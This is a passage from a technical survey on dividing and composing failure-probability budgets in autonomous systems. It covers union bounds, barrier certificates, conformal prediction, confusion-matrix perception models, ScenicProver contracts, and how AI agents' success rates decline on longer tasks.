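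Xu and colleagues restore the guarantee by choosing the shares on one half of the data and calibrating on the other, which makes the sets somewhat larger. Cleaveland and colleagues also set aside 50 of 646 trajectories for their weights. Ono and Williams can adjust their allowances freely because they calculate each violation probability from a known distribution. They would face the same problem if they estimated that distribution from a small sample and then optimised the allowances using the estimate.

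### A module that cannot meet its share

The square-root rule assumes that a team can reach any allowance by running enough tests. This is roughly true if the module fails much less often than its allowance. But if the detector's true failure probability is 0.006, an honest test campaign is unlikely to support an allowance of 0.005, and adding more crossings makes it even less likely.

The integrator could raise the detector's allowance to 0.007, but that would leave only 0.001 for the other two modules and triple their relative cost from 3,000 to 9,000. The detector team would also need about 41,000 crossings for an 80% chance of showing that the detector meets 0.007, because its true failure probability is so close to that limit. These crossings would cost about a million units, compared with about 24,000 for the whole original plan. If the detector's failure probability is above 0.008,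 the total budget, no division of the budget helps. The integrator then has to improve the detector, add another sensor, restrict the vehicle to easier conditions or ask for a larger budget. A small pilot test of each module before anyone signs a contract would reveal most such cases at little cost.

### Retraining one module

When the detector team retrains its network, it has to repeat its tests, and the best division of the budget may change. Suppose each new test costs 49 units instead of 25. The square roots of the costs are now 7, 2 and 1, so the best allowances become 0.0056, 0.0016 and 0.0008. The planner and brake teams would have to extend their campaigns to support their tighter allowances. Including their extra crossings, the relative cost is 9,500, compared with 9,800 if everyone keeps the old allowances, and a saving of 3% hardly justifies renegotiating two contracts.

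If costs change often, the integrator can set a price for risk instead of negotiating each share. *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tatonnement* develops such a market-based method for agents that share one limit on the probability of violating their mission's constraints. In the vehicle example, suppose each team pays three million cost units per unit of failure probability and chooses the allowance that minimises its total cost. The teams ask for 0.005, 0.002 and 0.001, without knowing each other's costs. After the detector's tests become more expensive, the requests total 0.010, so the integrator raises the price to about 4.69 million to bring the total back to 0.008.

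Retraining one module can also affect others whose allowances stay the same. Horchidan and colleagues point out that changing the threshold at one stage of a query changes the inputs of every later stage. In the same way, retraining the detector changes the reports that the planner receives. If the planner's contract covers every report within the fixed position error, its 0.002 still applies. If the planner team measured the 0.002 as an average over the old detector's reports, the team has to run its 1,497 crossings again.

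## How failure probabilities grow over long operation

The risk budget above covers one crossing of 30 seconds, but a delivery vehicle works for hours. Suppose a module fails at each time step with probability at most $e$. By the union bound, whatever the dependence between steps,

$$P(\text{at least one failure in } T \text{ steps}) \le T e.$$

If the failure probability is exactly $e$ and the steps are independent, the probability is $1-(1-e)^T$. At 10 decisions a second, an hour has 36,000 steps:

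| Failure probability per step | Bound for any dependence, one hour | Value under independence, one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3.6 (vacuous) | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| 0.000000028 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

A bound is vacuous if it is true but rules nothing out, as with any upper bound of 1 or more on a probability. Suppose a module makes 10 decisions per second and each is right with probability 99.99%. Adding the failure probabilities over an hour gives a bound of 3.6, which is vacuous, and if failures are independent, the module will almost certainly fail at least once. Using the same sum to keep the hourly failure probability to at most 0.001 requires a failure probability of about 0.000000028 per decision.

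*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies the sum to a robot's route and allows a different failure probability at each moment.

### When failure becomes certain

As with modules in a chain, conditional probabilities can take the place of independence. Let $r_t$ be the conditional risk at step $t$, the probability of failing there given that the module has not failed before. Then

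$$P(\text{no failure in } T \text{ steps}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1-r_t).$$

If the conditional risk is at most $e$ at every step, the failure probability is at most $1-(1-e)^T$.

The product also gives a limit in the other direction. If the conditional risk never falls below some constant $r > 0$, the probability of surviving $T$ steps is at most $(1-r)^T$, which tends to zero. Failure is then certain in the long run, however small $r$ is. There are three ways around this:

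- **Finite missions.** A vehicle with a conditional risk of one in a million per hour that retires after 10,000 hours fails with probability of about 0.01.
- **Shrinking risk.** If the risk in hour $n$ is $0.001/n^2$, the total over all time stays below 0.0017. A risk of $0.001/n$ does not shrink fast enough, and failure is still certain eventually, but after a million hours its probability is only 1.4%.
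- **Recovery.** A missed frame does no harm if the next frame shows the pedestrian and the planner reacts in time. If only three missed frames in a row cause a failure, and each frame fails independently with probability 0.0001, the hourly failure probability falls from 0.97 to about 0.00000004. Recovery usually lowers the conditional risk without making it zero, so it postpones failure. It removes the risk only if the system can recover from every error the module can make.

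### Clustered errors

The product $Te$ is the average number of bad steps. With $e = 0.0001$, the detector has on average 3.6 bad frames per hour, and the probability that an hour contains at least one depends on how they are spread:

| Pattern of bad frames | Probability of at least one in an hour |
|---|---|
| Independent of each other | 0.97 |
| In runs of 30 frames, with the runs independent | 0.11 |
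| All in one hour out of 1,000 | 0.001 |

Detector errors usually cluster in time, because a person half hidden behind a van in one frame is still half hidden a tenth of a second later. Thirty bad frames may therefore be a single failure that the union bound counts thirty times.

Clustering also undermines recovery. When misses come in runs of 30 frames, a rule that tolerates two missed frames in a row gives almost no protection, and the hourly failure probability is 0.11, compared with 0.00000004 if misses were independent. An integrator therefore can't assume clustering to argue that the sum is too pessimistic and then assume independence to argue that the system recovers.

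### Stochastic barrier certificates

An engineer who has a model of how the vehicle moves can sometimes avoid adding up the steps. The method uses a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never above its present value. An example is the money of a gambler who plays only fair or unfavourable games. If the quantity $W_k$ is never negative and starts at $W_0$, Ville's inequality limits the probability that it ever reaches a level $\lambda$:

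$$P\big(\max_k W_k \ge \lambda\big) \le \frac{W_0}{\lambda}.$$

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching $\lambda$. The expected amount is still at most $W_0$. If the gambler reaches $\lambda$ with probability $p$, the expected amount is also at least $p\lambda$, so $p \le W_0/\lambda$. This bound does not depend on the number of games, so someone who starts with 10 euros and cannot borrow has at most a 1% chance of ever holding 1,000.

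A stochastic barrier certificate transfers this to safety. It is a function $B$ of the system's state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state and is at most $\gamma$ in every starting state. If its expected value never rises from one step to the next, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most $\gamma$. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) traces this version, which covers unlimited time, to the first work on stochastic barrier certificates. Later researchers let the expected value rise by up to a constant $c$ per step, and called such functions c-martingales. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) gives the resulting bound for $T$ steps:

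$$P(\text{unsafe within } T \text{ steps}) \le \gamma + cT.$$

The proof applies Ville's inequality to $W_k = B(x_k) + c\,(T-k)$. The second term falls by $c$ at each step, which cancels the permitted rise in $B$.

Suppose the delivery vehicle's steering removes 10% of any sideways deviation $x_k$ at each step, while bumps add a random, normally distributed push $w_k$ with a standard deviation of 1 cm:

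$$x_{k+1} = 0.9\,x_k + w_k.$$

The vehicle starts in the middle of its path, so $\gamma = 0$, and it is unsafe once it is 100 cm off. Three possible certificates give very different bounds for an hour:

| Certificate $B(x)$ | Largest expected rise per step, $c$ | Bound for 36,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| $(x/100)^2$ | 0.0001 | 3.6 (vacuous) |
| $(x/100)^4$ | 0.0000002 | 0.007 |
| $(x/100)^6$ | 0.0000000012 | 0.00004 |

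The higher powers produce tighter bounds because they put almost no weight on the ordinary deviations of 2 or 3 cm. All three bounds are correct but far above the real probability, so a weak bound may mean only that the engineer chose a poor function. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) reports that its polynomial barriers gave tighter bounds in practice than earlier exponential ones.

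No certificate for this vehicle can have $c=0$, because a normally distributed push can be arbitrarily large and the conditional risk therefore never falls below a positive constant. A certificate with $c=0$ is possible if the disturbance shrinks with the deviation, as in $x_{k+1} = (0.9 + w_k)\,x_k$, where $w_k$ has mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The expected value of $x^2$ then falls by 18% each step, so a vehicle that starts 10 cm off has at most a 1% chance of ever being 100 cm off.

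Another version works with a safety margin $h$, which is negative in unsafe states and never above a maximum $M$. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) assumes that the expected margin after each step is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the present one, and proves that

$$P(\text{unsafe within } K \text{ steps}) \le 1 - \frac{h(x_0)}{M}\,\alpha^K.$$

For a system that starts with its full margin and has $\alpha = 0.9999$, the bound on the failure probability over an hour is 0.97, the same as for independent steps that each fail with probability 0.0001. So the bound also compounds when a certificate permits a small expected loss of margin at every step. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) obtains its bound in a similar way, by rescaling and shifting the lost margin so that it forms a supermartingale. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* also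 uses Freedman's inequality, which accounts for how far the quantity can move in one step and how much it varies.

The condition on the expected value is hard to meet for a learned component because it must hold in every state, given everything that has happened so far. If the detector misses people in runs of 30 frames, the state must record whether a run is under way, and the engineers need a bound on how much worse things can get during that run. They seldom have a model of how this happens. Certificates work better for the steering and brakes, with the detector's error treated as a bounded disturbance.

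### Testing whole episodes

The detector team can avoid modelling dependence between steps by treating a whole crossing as one trial. A crossing passes only if all 300 steps pass, so the result accounts for any clustering of failures within the crossing. As shown earlier, 598 clean crossings support a failure probability of at most 0.005 per crossing.

Working up from single steps would take far more data. To get 0.005 from the union bound, the team needs a failure probability of 0.0000167 per step, which takes about 180,000 independent clean steps. The 598 crossings contain almost that many frames, but frames from the same crossing are not independent. If the team checked one random frame from each crossing to keep the samples independent, it would need about 180,000 crossings.

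Testing whole episodes bounds the failure probability only over the length of one episode. Suppose the vehicle makes 20 crossings an hour and its failure probability on each equals the full budget of 0.008. The union bound is 0.16 for an hour and 1.6 for a 10-hour working day, which is vacuous because it exceeds 1. Even if failures were independent, the vehicle would break at least one contract during the day with probability 0.80. Tests of single crossings also miss problems that develop slowly, such as dirt building up on the lens over a week.

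The integrator can use longer episodes, but they require more test time. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.001 per hour takes about 3,000 hours of testing without a failure. Showing that it is at most 0.01 per year of continuous operation takes 299 vehicle-years without a failure.

### The worst step of a trajectory

The same choice between single steps and whole runs arises in conformal prediction. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) had a robot's controller plan around regions that contain pedestrians' future positions with a chosen probability. They divided the permitted miss rate among the prediction steps, whereas the detector team calibrated the largest error in each whole crossing.

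Weisman, Shlezinger and Laufer-Goldshtein (2026), in *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions*, prove both guarantees for Kalman filters, which track a moving object from noisy measurements. For a miss rate of $\alpha$ over $T$ steps, the two approaches need different amounts of calibration data before the margins are finite:

$$\text{separate steps: } n \ge \frac{T}{\alpha} - 1, \qquad \text{largest error: } n \ge \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

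A crossing with 300 steps and a miss rate of 0.005 therefore requires 59,999 trajectories if the steps are handled separately, and 199 if the score is the largest error. Weisman and colleagues note that neither guarantee ensures small regions. When the score is the largest error, one step with large errors can widen the margins at all the others.

Cleaveland and colleagues weight the steps to prevent this. For their simulated pedestrians, the margin at the twentieth step was about 18 times as wide as at the first, because predictions get worse further into the future. In a second experiment, they predicted the altitude of a simulated fighter jet over 25 steps, aiming to cover the whole trajectory in 95% of cases. The weighted score did so in 95.3% of cases and the per-step approach in 99.3%.

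The gain was larger for the pedestrians than for the jet. With 20 steps and a total miss rate of 0.05, the per-step approach must use the 99.75th percentile of the errors at each step, while the weighted-score approach uses the 95th percentile of its score. The pedestrian errors had longer tails, so these percentiles were farther apart.

*Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (2022) reports the sizes of the regions directly. It estimates the error distribution of each step on half of the calibration data. On the other half, it chooses the margins so that the required share of complete series stays within all of them. With a 90% target, the results were:

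| Data | Steps | Coverage, steps added up | Region size, steps added up | Coverage, joint | Region size, joint | Reduction in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated particles, low noise | 25 | 97.3% | 1.97 | 91.3% | 1.08 | 45% |
| Simulated particles, high noise | 25 | 94.5% | 5.80 | 90.6% | 5.27 | 9% |
| Simulated drone | 10 | 91.6% | 32.2 | 90.0% | 17.1 | 47% |
| Daily COVID-19 cases | 50 | 95.4% | 610 | 90.5% | 409 | 33% |
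| Cars in traffic | 30 | 98.8% | 397 | 90.2% | 127 | 68% |

For the cars, the per-step regions covered every lane of the road, so a planner could not have used them. The joint regions were a third of the size. The joint method's advantage varies widely and nearly disappears when noise is high. With only 100 calibration series for COVID-19, it fell short of its target in one of three trials.

A trajectory-level guarantee covers only trajectories of the calibrated length, so a longer mission still needs several of them, and their miss rates add up. The guarantee also covers only the sampled moments. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* (2026) extends it to the time between samples by widening each region according to a known limit on how fast the state can change. If a pedestrian moves at up to 3 metres a second and the camera delivers 10 frames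 a second, the margin halfway between two frames has to grow by 15 cm.

### Whether AI agents fail at a constant rate

AI agents are programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps. There is no model of these steps from which to calculate a certificate, so researchers have instead studied how success falls as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, analysed results from the research organisation METR on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. METR measures a task's length by the time a human needs to complete it.

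Ord proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its risk of failure, given that it has not already failed, is the same for every minute of task length, measured in human working time. The probability of success then decays exponentially with task length, and each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the success probability. An agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long. The best model in the data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a half-life of 59 minutes. Its measured task length for 80% success was 15 minutes, compared with the 19 minutes predicted by a constant hazard rate.

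In February 2026 he withdrew the hypothesis. A reanalysis had fitted Weibull curves, which add a shape parameter $k$ to the exponential:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}.$$

Here $S(t)$ is the success rate on tasks of length $t$, and $s$ sets the time scale. The hazard rate is constant if $k=1$, falls during a task if $k<1$ and rises if $k>1$. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that every model had a $k$ below 1, mostly around 0.6, and that humans had about 0.37.

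If an agent has a half-life of one hour, a constant hazard rate implies 99% success on 52-second tasks. With $k=0.6$, tasks would have to be as short as 3 seconds for the agent to reach 99%, but it would succeed on 20% of four-hour tasks instead of 6%. The log-logistic curve that METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and puts the task length for 99% success about 20 times higher. Ord concludes that the lengths for 99% reliability are deeply uncertain.

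Ord (2025) had already mentioned another explanation for a falling hazard rate. Suppose that the hazard rate is constant within each task, but at every length half of the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 4 hours. The agent succeeds on 45% of one-hour tasks, so a single constant rate would predict 20% for two-hour tasks. The true figure is 36%, because almost all the successes at that length come from easy tasks. Pooling the hard and easy tasks therefore makes the hazard rate appear to fall.

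Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the success curve alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but that repeated runs of the same task can under certain assumptions. If the hazard rate is constant within tasks, the probability that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the probability that one run of a two-hour task succeeds (36% in the example). If the hazard rate fell during a task, the two short runs would both succeed less often than the long run, and if it rose, they would both succeed more often.

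Zhao applied this to two releases of METR's data, with about 42,000 and 24,000 runs. No model's 95% interval was entirely within the range that indicates a falling failure rate. In the older release, the intervals for the five strongest models were entirely within the range that indicates a rising rate, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. The evidence for a rising rate is weaker in the newer release. Three of the five strong models with enough runs from different batches still had intervals entirely within the rising range, but none of ten models did when Zhao used only tasks that humans had been timed on.

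The test assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length and that runs of the same task are independent. A technical fault that spoils several runs at once would look like a rising hazard rate. The paper is a preprint by one author, who says that AI assistants did much of the derivation and writing and that he checked the results himself. Its evidence seems strong enough to undermine the claim that the hazard rate falls, but not to establish that it rises.

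Two other studies from 2026 report that failures become more frequent as long tasks go on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* finds that the success rate decays geometrically with the number of steps, and that limiting the text the model keeps in view makes the decay steeper. It also reports that the hazard accelerates during a run. This does not fit well with geometric decay, which implies a constant hazard per step.

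*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared the success rates of 10 models over 23,392 episodes with the formula $(1-e)^T$. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks four times as long, the formula predicts 33%, but the model succeeded on 22%. The average success rate over all 10 models was 76% on short tasks, 60% on medium ones, 51% on long ones and 52% on very long ones. Raising the short-task average to the fourth power gives 34%, well below the 51% observed, although averaging over unequal models accounts for some of this difference.

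The study's early failures are more informative because errors cannot have accumulated much by then. For one model, GLM-4.5 Air, the share of episodes that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones, so the long tasks were probably harder from the start. This could also explain Zhao's rising rate, because difficulty for an agent may grow faster than the time a human needs.

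An engineer who writes a contract for an agent therefore can't safely calculate its reliability on long tasks from its reliability on short ones, or the reverse. Testing at the intended length avoids the problem. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds on at least 99% of day-long tasks, the engineer needs 299 independent tests of that length without a failure.

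## Using an estimated guarantee as another module's assumption

The planner's contract assumes that the detector's reports are right, but the detector team can offer only a probability estimated from tests. Let $A_2$ be the planner's assumption and $G_2$ its guarantee. The planner can break its guarantee when the assumption fails or in spite of the assumption holding, so

$$P(\neg G_2) = P(\neg A_2 \cap \neg G_2) + P(A_2 \cap \neg G_2) \;\le\; P(\neg A_2) + P(A_2 \cap \neg G_2).$$

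If the detector's guarantee implies $A_2$, the first term on the right is at most 0.005. The second term, the planner's failure probability under the implication reading, is at most 0.002. The planner's guarantee therefore fails in at most 0.007 of crossings, and repeating the step for the brake controller gives the same bound of 0.008 as before.

The inequality counts every crossing with a wrong report as a system failure, even if the planner stops in time, but this only makes the bound cautious. A more serious problem, which also arises after the detector is retrained, is that the planner's failure rate of 0.002 may depend on which acceptable reports it receives. Suppose the planner team tested with random position errors of up to half a metre in any direction, while the real detector always places people 0.4 metres too far away. Its reports satisfy the assumption, but the planner brakes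 late in every crossing and may fail more often than in the tests. Testing the planner with the real detector connected would reveal this.

### Errors in the situations that matter

Upstream teams often state an average failure probability, while the downstream module assumes something about particular moments. If the overall failure probability is $\varepsilon$, the failure probability in a situation that occurs with probability $q$ can be as high as $\varepsilon/q$, as with the detector at dusk.

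Suppose the detector is right in 99.9% of frames. In one crossing out of 50, a person steps into the vehicle's path, and the planner needs correct reports during the last 20 frames before that moment. These make up 20 of every 15,000 frames, or 0.13%, so the detector could get three quarters of them wrong and still average 99.9%. To promise at most 1% errors in the critical frames from the average alone, the detector team would have to show an overall error rate of about one frame in 75,000. Testing the critical frames directly would take far less work.

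Errors can easily gather there, since a person who steps out from behind a van is both hard to see and urgent to notice. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, give measurements from a comparable case. They studied an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. Its neural network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading from a camera image. They sorted the distances into five positions and compared the network's answers with the truth on 11,108 images:

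| True position | Images | Correct answers | Mistaken for the centre line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 398 | 25% | 38% |
| Left | 2,693 | 37% | 63% |
| Centre line | 4,084 | 84% | – |
| Right | 3,304 | 66% | 34% |
| Far right | 629 | 36% | 24% |
| All | 11,108 | 62% | – |

The network is least accurate at the two outermost positions, where a single wrong command can take the aircraft off the taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute this to training data in which the aircraft mostly followed the centre line.

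### Models of perception built from confusion matrices

A contract that required correct answers from TaxiNet would be useless. The network gets the position wrong in 38% of images and the heading wrong in 30%, so the union bound on the probability of an error exceeds 1 after two steps. But many of these errors are harmless. For example, confusing "left" with "far left" does not change the controller's command.

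Păsăreanu and colleagues keep this information by using the whole confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network gives each answer for each true state. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide each row of the matrix by its total. Of the 7,035 images with a straight heading, the network classified 4,748 as straight, 2,139 as left and 148 as right, which gives probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021.
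2. Replace the camera and the network with a random draw from the row for the true state.
3. Connect this to models of the controller and of the aircraft's movement. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one.
4. Let PRISM calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway, or turns more than 35 degrees from its direction, within a given number of steps.

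The size of this perception model depends on the number of possible answers, not on the size of the network. An earlier paper, *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021), used confusion matrices to calculate the probability that a whole system meets its specification.

In the printed model, an aircraft that starts on the centre line, heading straight, needs at least three moves to leave the taxiway. On the most likely route, the network mistakes a straight heading for a left one and the controller steers right, with probability 0.27. The controller then twice fails to correct the course, with probabilities 0.20 and 0.17, so the route has a probability of about 0.009. The corresponding route on the left has a probability of about 0.00006, mainly because the network recognises 96% of left headings but only 52% of right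 headings. The aircraft therefore leaves the taxiway within three moves in about 0.9% of runs, whereas the sum of the average error rates gave no bound.

This calculation samples each error independently, although errors on consecutive images usually cluster. If the three errors on the right-hand route occurred together as often as their individual probabilities allow, the 0.9% could rise to about 17%. The model also treats errors in position and heading as independent, a simplification that Păsăreanu and colleagues make. A joint confusion matrix would avoid it.

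They also add a run-time guard, a set of rules on the network's internal values that flag images the network is likely to get wrong. The system discards a flagged image and takes another, and aborts after ten flagged images in a row. About 82% of the test images pass. Accuracy on these is 66% for position and 76% for heading, and the probability of leaving the taxiway within three moves falls to about 0.4%. The model gives an abort a probability of almost zero because it assumes that each new image passes with probability 0.82, independently of earlier images, but rain on the lens might make all ten fail.

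The confusion matrix comes from a sample, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the system's failure probability with a tool called FACT. PRISM analysed 30 steps in under 0.1 seconds, but in two hours FACT could not go beyond a setting that allows three moves, so the intervals cover only the shortest way off the taxiway. Even this required leaving out every error that never occurred in the data, such as mistaking the far left for the right. None of the 398 far-left images produced that error, but at 95% confidence its probability could still be as high as 0.0075. In a check for excessive turning on a shorter run, including these errors made little difference.

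Each row also averages over lighting and weather. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) therefore builds a separate perception model for each environmental condition. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) starts from recorded pairs of true and estimated trajectories and checks the resulting guarantee in the environment where the system will operate.

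Another approach is to estimate during operation whether the assumptions hold. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) combines the outputs of several such monitors, for instance by multiplying them, into one estimate of the probability that the system is safe. (The paper calls these estimates "confidence", but they are probabilities about the present situation, not about repeated test campaigns.) The combined estimate is accurate only if a violated assumption usually leads to a failure. If the system often stays safe despite violations, the estimate is too low. In experiments with a simulated mountain car and an underwater vehicle, the combined estimates predicted safety better than the individual monitors.

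### Confidence in several bounds at once

Suppose an integrator uses $k$ estimated bounds, each from a procedure that gives a false bound with probability at most $a$. As with the vehicle's three modules, the union bound applies, and all $k$ are true together with confidence at least

$$1 - ka,$$

however the test campaigns are related. If the evidence is independent, the confidence is at least $(1-a)^k$. For $a = 0.05$ the two rules compare as follows:

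| Number of bounds | Joint confidence, any evidence | Joint confidence, independent evidence | Level each bound needs for 95% jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85% | 85.7% | 98.33% (98.30% if independent) |
| 10 | 50% | 59.9% | 99.50% (99.49%) |
| 20 | 0% | 35.8% | 99.75% (99.74%) |

Independence matters mainly to an integrator who has to combine twenty 95% bounds after the tests are done. An integrator who plans ahead needs almost the same confidence level for each bound with or without independence, and raising that level from 95% to 99.75% takes only twice as many clean crossings.

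An integrator needs independent evidence to multiply two modules' confidence levels, and independent failures to multiply their success probabilities. Neither kind of independence implies the other. Two teams that draw separate random crossings from a simulator have independent evidence, even if fog makes both of their modules fail in the same crossings. Conversely, a detector and a brake controller may fail for unrelated reasons while the teams testing them measure distances with the same reference sensor. If that sensor is badly calibrated, both teams could miss failures and both bounds could be false.

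Vin and colleagues add the failure probabilities, which requires no assumption about how failures coincide, but they multiply the confidence levels, which assumes that the evidence is independent. Their tool, ScenicProver, can use a single simulation run as evidence for every contract on the components, so two bounds obtained this way need not be independent. Adding the probabilities that each bound is wrong would remove the problem and barely lower the combined confidence. For two bounds at 99.9% confidence, multiplying gives 99.8001% and this sum rule gives 99.8%.

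### Proofs, tests and assumptions in ScenicProver

ScenicProver automates this bookkeeping for a whole system. The user attaches to each basic contract a verification procedure, which can be a test campaign, a proof or an assumption. Tests give a Clopper-Pearson bound, and a proof counts only if the proof checker Lean 4 accepts it. The tool then derives bounds for the larger contracts with these rules:

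- **Refinement.** A bound for a contract also holds for any contract that it refines, at the same confidence.
- **Composition.** If two contracts hold with probabilities at least $p_1$ and $p_2$, at confidence $c_1$ and $c_2$, the composed contract holds with probability at least $p_1 + p_2 - 1$, at confidence $c_1c_2$. This is the union bound, stated for successes. The same rule applies when two contracts on one component must both hold.
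- **Weak merge.** Two contracts on one component may cover different conditions. Their weak merge assumes that at least one of the assumptions holds, and guarantees that at least one of the guarantees does.

Weak merge is new in this work. If $p_1$ applies to the situations that satisfy $A_1$, and $p_2$ to all the others, the merged contract holds with probability at least

$$p_1\,P(A_1) + p_2\,\big(1-P(A_1)\big).$$

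With $p_1 = p_2 = 0.95$, the result is 0.95, whereas requiring both contracts to hold would give 0.90. The shortfalls do not add because each situation falls under only one of the two bounds.

The rule requires $P(A_1)$, which may not be known exactly. When the contract for $A_1$ has a proof, the tool avoids needing this probability by drawing scenes from the full distribution. It counts each scene that satisfies $A_1$ as a pass and simulates only the others. This saves time when the initial scene already shows whether the assumption holds, as with the weather or the width of the car ahead.

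In the emergency-braking case, the car must always stay more than 5 metres behind the car ahead. The perception system takes the median of a radar, a laser and a camera reading, and its contract allows an error of up to 0.1 metres. If the radar and laser readings are both within 0.1 metres of the true distance, so is the median, whatever the camera reading is, because at most one of the three readings can be outside that range. Vin and colleagues used Lean to prove the median filter's contract and the controller's contract, which requires full braking when the estimated distance is too short. In the 65% of scenes where the radar or laser has no guarantee, the evidence for perception came from tests.

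In the other case, a drone must fly along a wall, stay at least 1 metre from the wall and the floor, and approach either surface whenever it is far away. It combines satellite positioning with a camera-based estimate of its own movement. The contracts cover good satellite reception and limited wind, which together account for 53% of scenes. Each method ran for 8 hours:

| | Braking, all conditions tested | Braking, weak merge | Drone, all conditions tested | Drone, weak merge |
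|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs that count | 3,594 | 3,643 | 1,752 | 1,738 |
| Violations | 220 | 197 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes without simulation | 0 | 1,876 | 0 | 1,980 |
| Bound for the tested part | 92.55% | 95.59% | 99.61% | 99.81% |
| Bound for the whole system | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.61% | 99.81% |
| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Vin and colleagues report that weak merge gave a better braking bound in 15 minutes than testing all conditions did in 8 hours. For the drone, weak merge took 4 hours to beat the 8-hour result from testing all conditions.

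In the braking case, the assumed inputs are an exact speedometer, the accuracy of the radar and laser in their rated conditions, and the 99% for full braking. The 99% lowers the final bound by one percentage point, and more perception testing could not raise the system's bound above 99%. For the drone, Vin and colleagues assume the accuracy of both position sensors and how closely the drone follows its commands in moderate wind. All the results hold for the simulated systems, not for a real car or drone.

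The paper describes the baseline for the car as testing the system as a monolith. According to the evidence it prints, however, the baseline tested only the perception contract and combined the result with the same proofs and the same assumed 99%. A test of the whole car would count the runs in which it came within 5 metres of the car ahead. Such runs may be much rarer than runs with a distance error above 0.1 metres, so this test might have given a better bound than either method. The drone baseline did test the complete drone.

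The braking figures also conflict. Both campaigns drew scenes from the same distribution, so if the assumed sensor guarantees hold in the simulator, both estimate the same probability that perception breaks its contract. But the perception system failed in 6.1% of the runs that covered all conditions and in 3.6% of the runs in the weak merge, a gap of about five standard errors, which is far more than chance would normally produce. In the conditions with no guarantee, the failure rate was 5.4%. For the overall rate to reach 6.1%, the system must also have failed in roughly 7.5% of runs in the rated conditions, which are all counted as passes in the argument.

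The most likely explanation is that the simulated radar or laser sometimes breaks the guarantee that Vin and colleagues assumed for it, although a fault elsewhere in the simulation could have the same effect. If the sensor is the cause, the improvement from 91.55% to 94.59% comes from a false assumption, and the rules are still sound. A few hundred test runs in the rated conditions would have exposed the problem. The drone's evidence shows no such conflict, but neither campaign had any failures, so it could hardly have shown one. The drone's weak merge also relies on 1,980 passes that nobody simulated.

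Vin and colleagues wrote the Lean proofs for the car by hand, which took a long time, and generated those for the drone with an AI coding assistant in a few minutes. How a proof is written doesn't affect the guarantee, because the tool generates the theorem from the contract and Lean checks the proof. However, Lean cannot check whether a simulated radar meets its specification.

### Passing conformal sets between modules

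A detector can also pass on its uncertainty as a conformal prediction set, and the next module must then work for every answer in the set. Bastani argues in his *Research Statement* that such sets are easier to add to existing software than probabilities are. A conventional robot planner can steer around a set of possible positions, but it would need a new algorithm to plan with a probability for each.

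Ramalingam, Park and Bastani (2024) extend this to whole programs in *Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction*. They represent each prediction set in a simple form, such as an interval for a position or a list of possible categories for an object. They then run the program on these sets by abstract interpretation, which computes a set guaranteed to contain every result the program could produce from the given inputs. If the input sets contain the true values, the output set contains the true result. Processing a set therefore doesn't increase the probability of a miss, but if several learned modules supply sets, their miss rates add up.

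Their example counts the people within 300 pixels of the left edge of an image. If the interval for one person's position runs from 280 to 320, that person may or may not belong in the count, so the count becomes a range. In the image they show, the true count is 2, but the detector misses someone and the ordinary program returns 1. The program that works with sets returns the range from 0 to 2, which contains the true count but is fairly uninformative.

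Sets tend to grow when they are composed, because the calculation must allow for all the errors being as bad as possible at once. Suppose the delivery vehicle knows a person's position along the road to within 0.5 metres and its own to within 0.3 metres, and each margin fails in 0.25% of crossings. Adding the margins gives 0.8 metres for the distance between them, which fails in at most 0.5% of crossings. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a margin calibrated directly on the distance would need to be only about 0.54 metres for the same failure rate.

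Ramalingam and colleagues therefore also calibrate some intermediate results when the whole program is available in advance. In the counting example, calibrating the count itself gives a range from 1 to 3. The true count must lie in both ranges unless one misses it, so the program can return their overlap, 1 to 2. Each extra calibration uses part of the permitted miss rate and ties the guarantee to one program. They report that, on programs that process handwritten digits and everyday photographs, the sets met the coverage target and were of reasonable size.

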